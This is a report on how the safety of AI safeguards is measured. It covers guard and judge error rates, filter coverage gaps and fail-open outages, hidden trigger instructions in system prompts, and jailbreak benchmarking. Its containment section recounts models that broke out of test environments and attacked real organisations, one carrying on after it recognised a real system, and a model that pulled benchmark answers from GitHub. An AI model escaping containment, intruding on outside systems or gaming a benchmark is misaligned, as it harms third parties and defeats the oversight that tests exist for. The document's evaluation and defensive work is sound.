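An average score equals the true harm rate only if the guard's scores are calibrated on these answers. Without that assumption, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of the harm that the guard doesn't recognise. The calculation is easiest with flags instead of scores. If the guard flags answers that score 0.5 or higher, an average score of at most 3.8% means that it flags at most 7.6% of answers, since a larger share would push the average above 3.8%. Counting the flagged answers directly usually gives a tighter limit.

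Let *H* be the event that an answer is harmful and *F* the event that the guard flags it. Every harmful answer is either flagged or not, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *F*) + P(*H* and not *F*).

The first term can't exceed P(*F*). If the guarantee limits P(*F*) to *a*, then

P(*H*) ≤ *a* + P(*H* and not *F*).

The guarantee does not cover the last term. If *a* is 1% and 3% of the unflagged answers are harmful, the bound on true harm is 1% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 4%, four times the certified figure.

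| Limit on flagged answers | Harm among unflagged answers | Bound on true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3.97% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3.10% |
| 0% | 3% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.50% |

Tightening the certificate tenfold barely helps in this example, and even a certificate of zero leaves the bound at 3%. Having people label a random sample of unflagged answers would be more useful. If they find no harm in 300, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm among unflagged answers is below about 1%. Combined with a certificate of 1%, also at 95% confidence, this gives a bound of about 2%, but with only 90% confidence because either part could be wrong.

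Rewriting rejected answers can make the missing term larger. Kang and colleagues prove that their procedure, without the step that disturbs the model's internal state, produces the model's original answers restricted to those the guard accepts. The proof assumes that the guard would reject any complete answer that begins with a rejected passage. Suppose that for some prompt the guard accepts 80% of the model's answers, and 3% of the accepted ones are harmful. A filter that replaces rejected answers with a refusal would deliver a harmful answer 2.4% of the time (0.8 × 3%), while a system that rewrites until the guard accepts would deliver one 3% of the time.

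In an extreme case, the model writes only harmful answers to a prompt, and the guard misses 1% of them. A plain filter would let harm through once in a hundred attempts. Rewriting until the guard accepts an answer would let harm through every time, and that answer would have a low risk score because the guard had accepted it. Most models can also produce a harmless answer or a refusal, so the real effect should be much smaller. But the certificate can't show how large the effect is, because the same guard accepts the answers and calculates the risk.

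### When the judge shares the guard's errors

Ordinary safety tests have the same problem if the judge makes the same mistakes as the guard. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, the model gave 50 harmful answers and the guard let five through. If the evaluator also used that guard as the judge, at the same threshold, the judge would label all five as harmless. The measured harm rate would be zero no matter how many harmful answers the guard missed.

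A different judge can also be misleading. Suppose it recognises 45 of the original 50 harmful answers, but only one of the five that got past the guard. Its count falls from 45 to one when the guard is switched on, so the guard appears to reduce harm 45-fold when the real reduction is tenfold. Leaving false alarms aside,

measured harm = P(harmful and missed by the guard) × P(judge detects it, given that the guard missed it).

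The evaluator needs the judge's detection rate on the cases the guard misses, which is 20% in this example. The judge's overall detection rate of 90% is of little use here.

Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label which jailbreaks had succeeded, then relabelled the same answers with Qwen3-14B. Their main finding, that the prompt filter rated successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones, held with both sets of labels. This makes it less likely that a quirk of Llama Guard produced the result, though the two language models could still make some of the same mistakes.

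The choice of judge can greatly change a result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. A trained classifier found 94 successes, and Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions found four. With another attack, the classifier found no successes and Qwen3-30B found 56, so neither judge was always stricter.

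Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but they did read one model's 50 selected answers to the translated requests. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, which avoids refusal phrases but helps nobody do harm. A guard evaluated on such answers could get a lot of safety credit for blocking useless text.

False alarms matter more when a judge scores several answers per request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 harmless answers to a request as a success. When the researchers sent each original request to Llama 2 a hundred times, the success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases and 50% when judged by Qwen3-30B. An evaluator who uses the best of many attempts therefore has to validate the judge on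 that whole procedure.

A judge from the same company as the model may be biased towards it, but evaluators can check for this. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often four AI systems recommended products missing from a catalogue, using a judge from the same company as one of the systems. Compared with human labels, the judge overestimated this rate by 4.1 percentage points for its own company's system and 3.9 for the others, a negligible difference. The overall bias was small partly because the judge's errors offset each other: it wrongly marked 16 products as missing and eight as present. The labelling form also displayed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the people checking it.

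### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the measured rate. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers and *p* the share that the judge flags. *Se* is the judge's sensitivity, another name for recall, and *Sp* is its specificity. The flagged answers are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows in its derivation:

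*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that misses 10% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones. If this judge scored a safety test, a perfectly safe system would appear to be 30% harmful. Suppose a guard cuts the true harm rate from 50% to 5%. The measured harm rate would be 60% before and 33% after, so the guard would seem to reduce harm by a factor of less than two. Correcting the second figure gives (0.33 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 5%, which is the true rate and a tenfold reduction from 50%.

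The correction is exact if the evaluator knows both error rates and they apply to the answers in the test. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from a limited number of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). If a safety judge had the same error rates and flagged 10% of answers, the corrected harm rate would be 8.1%.

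The same record is much less useful at low harm rates. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 0.7% to 9%. If the judge flags 5% of a system's answers, the actual harm rate could be close to zero or about 5%. Deployed systems with good safeguards have low harm rates, so an evaluator needs many labelled harmless answers to make the correction precise enough to use.

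If the judge flags fewer answers than its estimated false-alarm rate predicts, the corrected rate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative, and one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels. Evaluators can replace a negative estimate with zero, but the zero isn't evidence that harm is absent.

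The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable well before that point, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the labels.

If a judge never flags anything, no correction can reveal the harm it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers. The judge flagged none of them, so the corrected defect rate was zero or below, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

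For external safeguards, the hardest condition to meet is that the judge's error rates stay the same. A guard removes the harmful answers that are easiest to recognise, and the judge may do much worse on the rest. Suppose that 2% of the answers that get past a guard are harmful, and the judge has a specificity of 99%. Its sensitivity is 90% on harmful answers in general but only 30% on those the guard misses. The judge then flags 0.6% + 0.98% = 1.58% of the answers. Using the general sensitivity in the formula gives a harm rate of 0.65%, about a third of the true rate, while using 30% gives the correct 2%.

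The evaluator should therefore estimate the judge's error rates on answers that this guard has passed, and estimate them again after changing the guard or the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the harm rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample).

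The factor λ determines the judge's weight. If the judge flags nothing in either set, the adjustment is zero and the estimate equals the human rate, so defects that people found still count. The human-labelled sample must still resemble the full test and, if harmful answers are rare, be large enough to contain some.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker can provide a stronger guarantee than a guard or a judge because it applies exact rules. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are consistent, it never accepts a proof of a false statement, which makes it *sound*. It may reject a correct argument that is badly written, but this only causes delay.

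The gap formula also covers proof checking if we read "harmful" as "false" and "not flagged" as "accepted". For a sound checker, the term that no guard could remove is zero, however unreliable the proof's author is. Even if a model wrote a thousand wrong proofs for every correct one, the proofs that Lean accepted would be as trustworthy as if a careful mathematician had written them.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 show why it matters whether the check was run. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.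 If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and about 216 do not.

The model's low success rate on the 4,000 problems is irrelevant to the 156 but matters for the others. Suppose the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems correctly, and a learned judge accepted all of these along with 1% of the 3,650 wrong solutions. The judge would pass about 37 wrong solutions, almost one in ten of those it accepted, whereas a sound checker would pass none.

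OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence for the theory, because one error caused all three withdrawals. Most of the main results have no Lean proof, so a single error occurring at random would more likely than not have fallen in that group.

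Outside mathematicians made a similar distinction between the two groups. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had warned that unformalised results could contain errors, so it didn't claim the checker's guarantee for the whole collection, although readers of a headline about 722 proofs could easily assume that it did.

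Even a correct Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement that Lean checked. Someone has to judge whether this statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover all networks of a certain kind, but its formal version includes an extra condition that no network can meet. Lean would accept a valid proof of it, and the theorem would be true but apply to no networks. A subtly wrong definition can have the same effect and is harder to notice.

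In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results and released a Lean proof for each. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, remarked that the Lean proofs did not mean that all ten results proved what they were supposed to. The model that found the arguments had also formalised them. If it misunderstood a problem, it could have carried the misunderstanding into the formal statement, and Lean would not have detected it. This resembles a judge that shares the guard's errors, but it is easier to fix because a mathematician can independently write or check the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

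Safety engineers would face the same question with a verified filter, such as a program proven never to output any string on a blocklist. The proof would hold for every input, including those attackers choose, a guarantee that no test of a learned guard can provide. But if the list omits a dangerous recipe, or a user asks for the recipe in another language, the program can output it without violating the theorem. "Contains no listed string" is easy to formalise, but nobody has a formal definition of "helps someone make a weapon".

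### Dividing the credit

The model, the tool and the evaluator each have to supply part of a claim, and the division changes with its wording.

| Claim | Supplied by the model | Supplied by the tool | Supplied by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's average score on new answers is at most 3.8% | The drafts | The scores and the rejection of high-scoring drafts | Calibration prompts that resemble real traffic |
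| At most 4% of answers are harmful | The drafts | A limit on flagged answers | An independent estimate of harm among unflagged answers |
| The formal theorem is true | The proof | A check of every step | Acceptable axioms |
| The published mathematical claim is true | The proof, and often the formal statement | A check of every step | A judgment that the formal statement matches the claim |

In the mathematical cases, the model deserves credit for finding a proof, but we can believe the theorem because Lean checked the proof. A C-SafeGen certificate is similarly poor evidence about the model, because a badly trained model with a strict guard could get the same bound as a well-trained one. The certified figure therefore does not carry over to a product that uses the model without the guard.

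The guarantees also differ in how long they last. A proof that Lean has accepted stays valid whichever model the company runs next. If the company retrains its guard, a score of 3.8% no longer means the same thing, and if the company replaces the model, the old calibration answers no longer represent what users receive. In either case the evaluator has to recalculate the bound, and people have to label a new sample of unflagged answers before the bound can support a claim about harm.

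## Dependencies that the evaluation assumed but did not test

Even an up-to-date bound applies only to answers that the guard checks. *Coverage* is the share of relevant traffic that passes through a safeguard at all. If a share *c* of harmful answers goes through a guard with miss rate *m*, the guard lets *c* × *m* of them through, and the other 1 − *c* reach users unchecked:

residual = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*).

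If a safeguard covers 99% of traffic and has a 1% miss rate, the residual is 0.99% + 1% = 1.99%. An evaluator who tested only the guarded route would have reported 1%, so including the untested 1% of traffic nearly doubles the result.

| Coverage | Miss rate | Residual | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1.00% | 100-fold |
| 99% | 1% | 1.99% | 50-fold |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.10% | 91-fold |
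| 99% | 0% | 1.00% | 100-fold |
| 90% | 1% | 10.9% | 9-fold |

At 99% coverage, even a perfect classifier can't reduce harm more than a hundredfold. Making the existing classifier ten times as accurate would lower the residual from 1.99% to 1.10%, and sending all traffic through it unchanged would lower the residual slightly more.

In the formula, *c* is the guard's coverage of harmful traffic, but a company is more likely to know the guard's coverage of all traffic. If 1% of all requests but 20% of the harmful ones take an unguarded route, *c* is 80% and the residual is 20.8%. Someone who knows about the unguarded route can send everything through it, so the guard should get no credit against that person.

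### Requests that the filter never checks

Microsoft documents several such gaps in the filter on Azure, its cloud service. According to the *Content filtering overview*, the filter checks prompts and answers for every model that Microsoft sells directly on Azure, except audio models such as Whisper. It can look for hostile instructions hidden in documents, but only if the programmer has marked which parts of the prompt are documents. An older version of the guide, *Content filtering*, lists eight languages on which Microsoft specifically trained and tested its main filters, and warns that quality may vary in others. The filter would still check a request in Zulu, but its miss rate for English may not apply.

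If the filter is down or too slow, Azure answers the request without filtering. Engineers call this *failing open*, whereas a system that *fails closed* would refuse the request. The customer still receives the usual success code and has to look for an error message to learn that the answer was not filtered. Failing open may be reasonable for an office assistant whose filter mostly catches insults, but would be a poor choice for a model that can help with pathogens.

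Microsoft gives no figure for how often such outages occur. If the filter worked 99.9% of the time, random outages would only raise a residual of 1% to about 1.1%. The effect would be larger if attackers could recognise an outage, or cause one by making the filter too slow. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts in one afternoon will probably see no outage, so it is better to disable the filter deliberately and record what the system does.

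A filter may also work on one route to a model and not on another. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, describes attaching a filter to a GPT-4.1 deployment and failing to trigger any of its categories through an agent that used the deployment. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in the "Try it out" interface but not when an agent called the model, and that other users had reported similar problems. This is one case from a support forum, and the moderator didn't know the cause. Still, an evaluator who had tested the deployment directly would have credited the agent with a filter that didn't work there.

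Even when a filter checks every request, what happens after a block can depend on whether the request came through an app or the API. Fable 5's apps switch to an Opus model by default, but Anthropic lets users turn this off so that the conversation pauses instead. The API does not switch models by default. These differences can affect the harm rate. If the classifiers blocked 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and Opus gave harmful answers to 2% of those 950, app users with default settings would receive 19 harmful answers that API customers with default settings would not. Some would be less dangerous than Fable 5's own answers because Opus is less capable, but a test through the API with default settings would miss all 19.

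### Exempted customers

Developers also remove safeguards for customers they trust. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had manually checked some organisations' legitimacy, policy compliance and information security, then given their users models whose output its classifiers did not restrict. It now has verification programmes for this and, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers its most capable model for hacking and biology research to organisations that pass. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions, and Microsoft lets approved Azure customers turn content filters off.

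The classifier does not screen requests from exempted customers. Protection then depends on the vetting and on each customer's own security, and a test of the classifier measures neither. If the vetting works, customers who send 1% of all requests will send much less than 1% of the harmful ones, so exempting them will hardly reduce coverage of harmful traffic. But anyone who steals an approved customer's login also gets the unfiltered model. To credit the vetting, an evaluator would have to test it, for example by applying for an exemption in the name of an invented laboratory.

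Some exemptions affect monitoring instead of blocking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention until the company introduces a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until then, Anthropic presumably can't search these customers' past conversations for signs of misuse. An evaluator who credits account monitoring should find out how many customers have this arrangement.

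### Safeguards that change after the test

The August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% within two months of the model's release. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

A drop in fallbacks provides almost no evidence about how many harmful requests a classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 biology requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new one blocks 15,000 of the same requests. Fallbacks would drop by 85% whether those 15,000 included all 50 harmful requests or none of them. Evaluators who measured the miss rate in June would therefore need to measure it again in August.

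The update also reached customers at different times. Anthropic released it on its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. For a while, two companies using Fable 5 could have different classifiers depending on where they bought access. The delay was safe in this case because customers of the other suppliers kept the stricter version. If an update fixed a weakness in the classifiers, the same delay would leave those customers exposed after Anthropic's own customers were protected.

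Sometimes the definition of a violation changes as well. Anthropic says that the hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and attributes part of this drop to a new rule that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Letting such a request through used to count as a miss but is now correct. To tell whether detection has improved, an evaluator has to label the same requests by the same rule for both versions.

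A safeguard can act without the user noticing. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's launch text for Fable 5, which describes a safeguard against using the model to develop competing AI systems. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on this kind of work before the change may have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

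### Open and stolen weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and decide which filters to install. Meta offers Llama Guard alongside its Llama models but can't make anyone use it. The low success rate that Xin and colleagues measured with Llama Guard around Mistral-7B applies only where the operator runs the guard, and a person who downloads Mistral-7B to do harm will leave the guard out. External safeguards therefore earn no credit against deliberate misuse of published weights, although a company that hosts the same model behind a filter can claim credit for its own service.

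Theft has the same effect on a model that the developer keeps private. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic states that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't quantify this chance, but suppose the state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and, if that fails, a 1% chance of getting past the public safeguards. Its total chance of success is then 10% + 90% × 1%, or 10.9%, and a perfect classifier would reduce this only to 10%. Against such an attacker, the credit given to the safeguards depends almost entirely on how well the company protects its weights.

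The classifiers on advanced biology are there mainly because Mythos 5 might help well-resourced teams develop new weapons. States are among the actors with the most resources for such work, and they are also the most able to avoid the classifiers altogether by stealing the weights. The classifiers still help against other well-funded groups, which may be unable to steal the weights, and Anthropic judges that they significantly reduce the risk. In June, Anthropic also said it did not believe such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the danger of access was greater than for other models on the market. In August, however, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An evaluator who relies on these states' lack of interest is relying on something that could change even if the model and its safeguards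 stay the same.

### Can a test detect a changed component?

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used small open models to test whether evaluators could notice a missing or altered component from a system's answers. They divided a deployed system into six components: the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools, the document retrieval, the supporting software, and a postprocessor that edits finished text. They changed one component at a time and gave 120 tasks to the unchanged system and to each of the six altered ones. The tasks included answering factual questions, choosing a tool, keeping a secret and deciding whether a policy allowed a request. Repeating this for three pairs of models and three random seeds produced 7,560 scored examples.

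| Evaluator | Accepted from the unchanged system | Accepted from altered systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Su and colleagues' results suggest that none of the evaluators could be relied on to notice a change to the system. Even when asked to look for signs of tampering, GPT-5-nano flagged 54% of the answers from the unchanged system and 53% of those from a system with an altered prompt. Su and colleagues also conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at noticing tampering, since they accepted more answers from altered systems. The evidence for this trend is weak, because both judges also accepted more answers from the unchanged system, and Qwen3-8B separated altered from unchanged systems slightly better than the fixed rules did.

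Many of the altered systems gave good answers, so accepting those answers was not a mistake. The danger comes from a change that has no effect until someone sends an input the test didn't include. To create one, the researchers hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a certain word appeared. On the ordinary tasks, the altered systems made the same decisions as the originals at least 96.6% of the time. On 58 requests containing the word, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful outputs 48% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 81% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%.

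The paper also proves a limit on what any test of outputs can achieve. For each test input, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of answers, and let ε be the average of these differences. If an evaluator sees *N* answers, then

P(reports a change, given a change) − P(reports a change, given no change) ≤ *N* × ε.

If ε is 0.1%, 100 answers can give the evaluator an advantage of at most ten percentage points over guessing. If ε is zero, no number of answers helps. Testing can work when ε is larger. By the paper's other bound, (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) answers are enough to tell the systems apart with an error probability of at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 74,000 answers. The bound applies only if the evaluator knows which difference to look for. If someone has switched a guard off for a single subject, ε is zero on every test that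 doesn't raise that subject.

Su and colleagues therefore propose that evaluation reports identify each component as well as giving a score. The report would list a hash for each component, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes, and state whether it rests on the developer's declaration alone or on stronger evidence, such as a signed build record. In the main experiment, comparing hashes detected all six kinds of change and showed which component was different.

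The comparison can find changes only in the components on the list. When the researchers put the hidden instruction into the chat template, the unlisted code that formats a conversation for the model, every hash matched, but 86% of the answers to requests with the trigger word were harmful. The comparison also flags harmless changes. Rewording the system prompt changed its hash without changing any decision. The simple version also relies on the developer to report the hashes honestly.

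The proposed list has no separate entry for an input filter, and an output filter would presumably count as part of the postprocessor. To cover external safeguards, the list would need to include each guard classifier's version, threshold and exemptions. Even if the configuration matched the list, answers could reach users unchecked during an outage like those Microsoft describes. An evaluator would therefore also need a record of how many requests each filter had processed.

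### Containment during the test itself

Tests of hacking ability often run with the classifiers off, so isolation from the internet has to protect everyone outside the test. In 2026 several developers found that the isolation they had assumed didn't exist.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of one of three real organisations. The runs used a test environment from Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but neither company knew that the connection was open. Semafor reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement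 that the contractor's tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet". Three competing developers thus relied on one contractor's setup, which was a possible common cause of failure for all of them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures measure how often a model used the open connection to attack something real. They don't measure the failure rate of the isolation, which is how often the connection was open. Most models stayed within the simulated network even though nothing prevented them from leaving, so thousands of uneventful runs were poor evidence that the isolation worked.

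Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either company could have checked the isolation, and Anthropic acknowledges that validating every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A simple, basic check for an open connection is to try to reach an outside address from every machine the model can use before each series of runs.

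The false assumption about the network removed one layer of protection and weakened another, the models' own safeguards. The models had their usual safety training, but because the instructions said that nothing was real, they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another continued after recognising a real system. The models might have been more cautious if the instructions had been accurate. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, which is plausible, but it cites no test. Replaying the six runs in a properly sealed environment with the classifiers on would test this claim.

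Monitoring did not make up for this. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular explains that existing monitoring tools also flag legitimate test behaviour, because models in a hacking test are supposed to attack the simulated target. Even the later review may have been incomplete. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic found a fourth incident when it searched about 481 million transcripts. The Record points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful". Without a total, outsiders can't estimate how often the containment failed.

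Both companies changed their procedures. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on contractors, and was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes, though in an AI-generated summary. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers and to recheck environments before each run. Rechecking matters because one fictional target had the same name as a real website, and someone may later start using a name that was unused when the test was designed.

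According to Semafor, Irregular has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. This makes the isolation easier to verify but may make the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator who reads a low score from a sealed environment should consider that an attacker's model would have resources the tested model lacked.

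The checks that would have found Irregular's open connection would not have prevented every failure that year. In the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape from a test environment that really was isolated. A simple connection test beforehand could have passed and given false reassurance. To credit a sandbox with containing a model that has strong hacking skills, evaluators therefore also need to search thoroughly for ways out and have monitoring that can stop a run if the model uses one they missed.

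A gap in containment can also distort a test's results. ComplexDiscovery reports that an overly permissive list of allowed sites let Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, retrieve benchmark answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Such a score overstates the model's ability and is not comparable with a score from a sealed environment.

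## From safeguard tests to a claim about risk

Even a properly sealed test measures only what the testers achieved. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the harm that will follow, which also depends on who will attack the system, how long they will keep trying and how quickly the company will notice a successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute has published a general procedure for turning test results into such an estimate and, with outside researchers, a detailed example.

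### The five-step procedure

In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer works through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
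3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, for example from red-teaming, existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The institute suggests turning a company's usage rules into requirements. A rule against malicious cyber attacks would become a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. If this requirement is taken literally, one successful attack would show that the safeguards fail it, and no number of failed attacks could prove that they meet it. The fifth step therefore needs a statement of how much risk the developer will accept. The procedure does not cover protection against model theft,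 so a claim about states that might steal the weights needs a separate argument.

A later post, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, addresses the remaining questions of which measurements to use and what threshold on them corresponds to a given level of risk.

### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete argument for an imaginary developer. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim in the paper's safety case is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above a threshold *T*, which could be measured in expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer chooses *T* by translating the risk levels in its safety policy into numbers. Because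 the unprotected model is dangerous, the developer aims to show that safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without them.

The argument covers one kind of attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The top claim then depends on these sub-claims:

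| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Helping novices in this one way is the only serious route to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The red-team test does not overstate the safeguards | Red-teamers with more skill than novices, at least equal resources and large payments for success; requests that experts consider representative |
| The test does not overstate how much account bans slow attackers down | A separate test of getting past identity checks, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
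| The risk model does not understate the risk | Expert assessment |
| The forecast for the next month is below *T* | The output of the risk model |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same policies, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to want and be able to remove them |

### From hours of red-teaming to expected harm

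Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Banning the red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks. If it takes six hours, a red-teamer who worked for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts scores 70 hours.

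The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If an attacker with the unprotected assistant would make *Q* requests a day, then

*p*post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*pre(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*pre(*t*) and *p*post(*t*) are the chances of success after *t* days with the unprotected and the protected assistant. Attackers end up with the same help as before, but it takes them longer. To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the times that attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant gives the assistant's own contribution. (As printed, the paper's formula for that world uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, presumably by mistake.)

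For example, suppose attackers make five requests a day without safeguards, and getting each one past the safeguards takes another 0.3 days. Each request then takes 0.5 days instead of 0.2, so everything takes 2.5 times as long. With safeguards, attackers get as much done in 75 days as they would in 30 days without them. In 30 days, they get only 12 days' work done, which is too little to succeed. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

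| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 75 days | 15% | 0.5% | 6% | 2% |
| 150 days | 5% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.175% | 3.0% | 0.55% |

With one attempt a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the unprotected assistant would add 28.25 expected deaths a year and the protected one 3.75. If *T* is five deaths, the developer may release the protected assistant. Most of the reduction comes from the impatient 80%, who give up before they get past the safeguards.

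### The one-month reaction time

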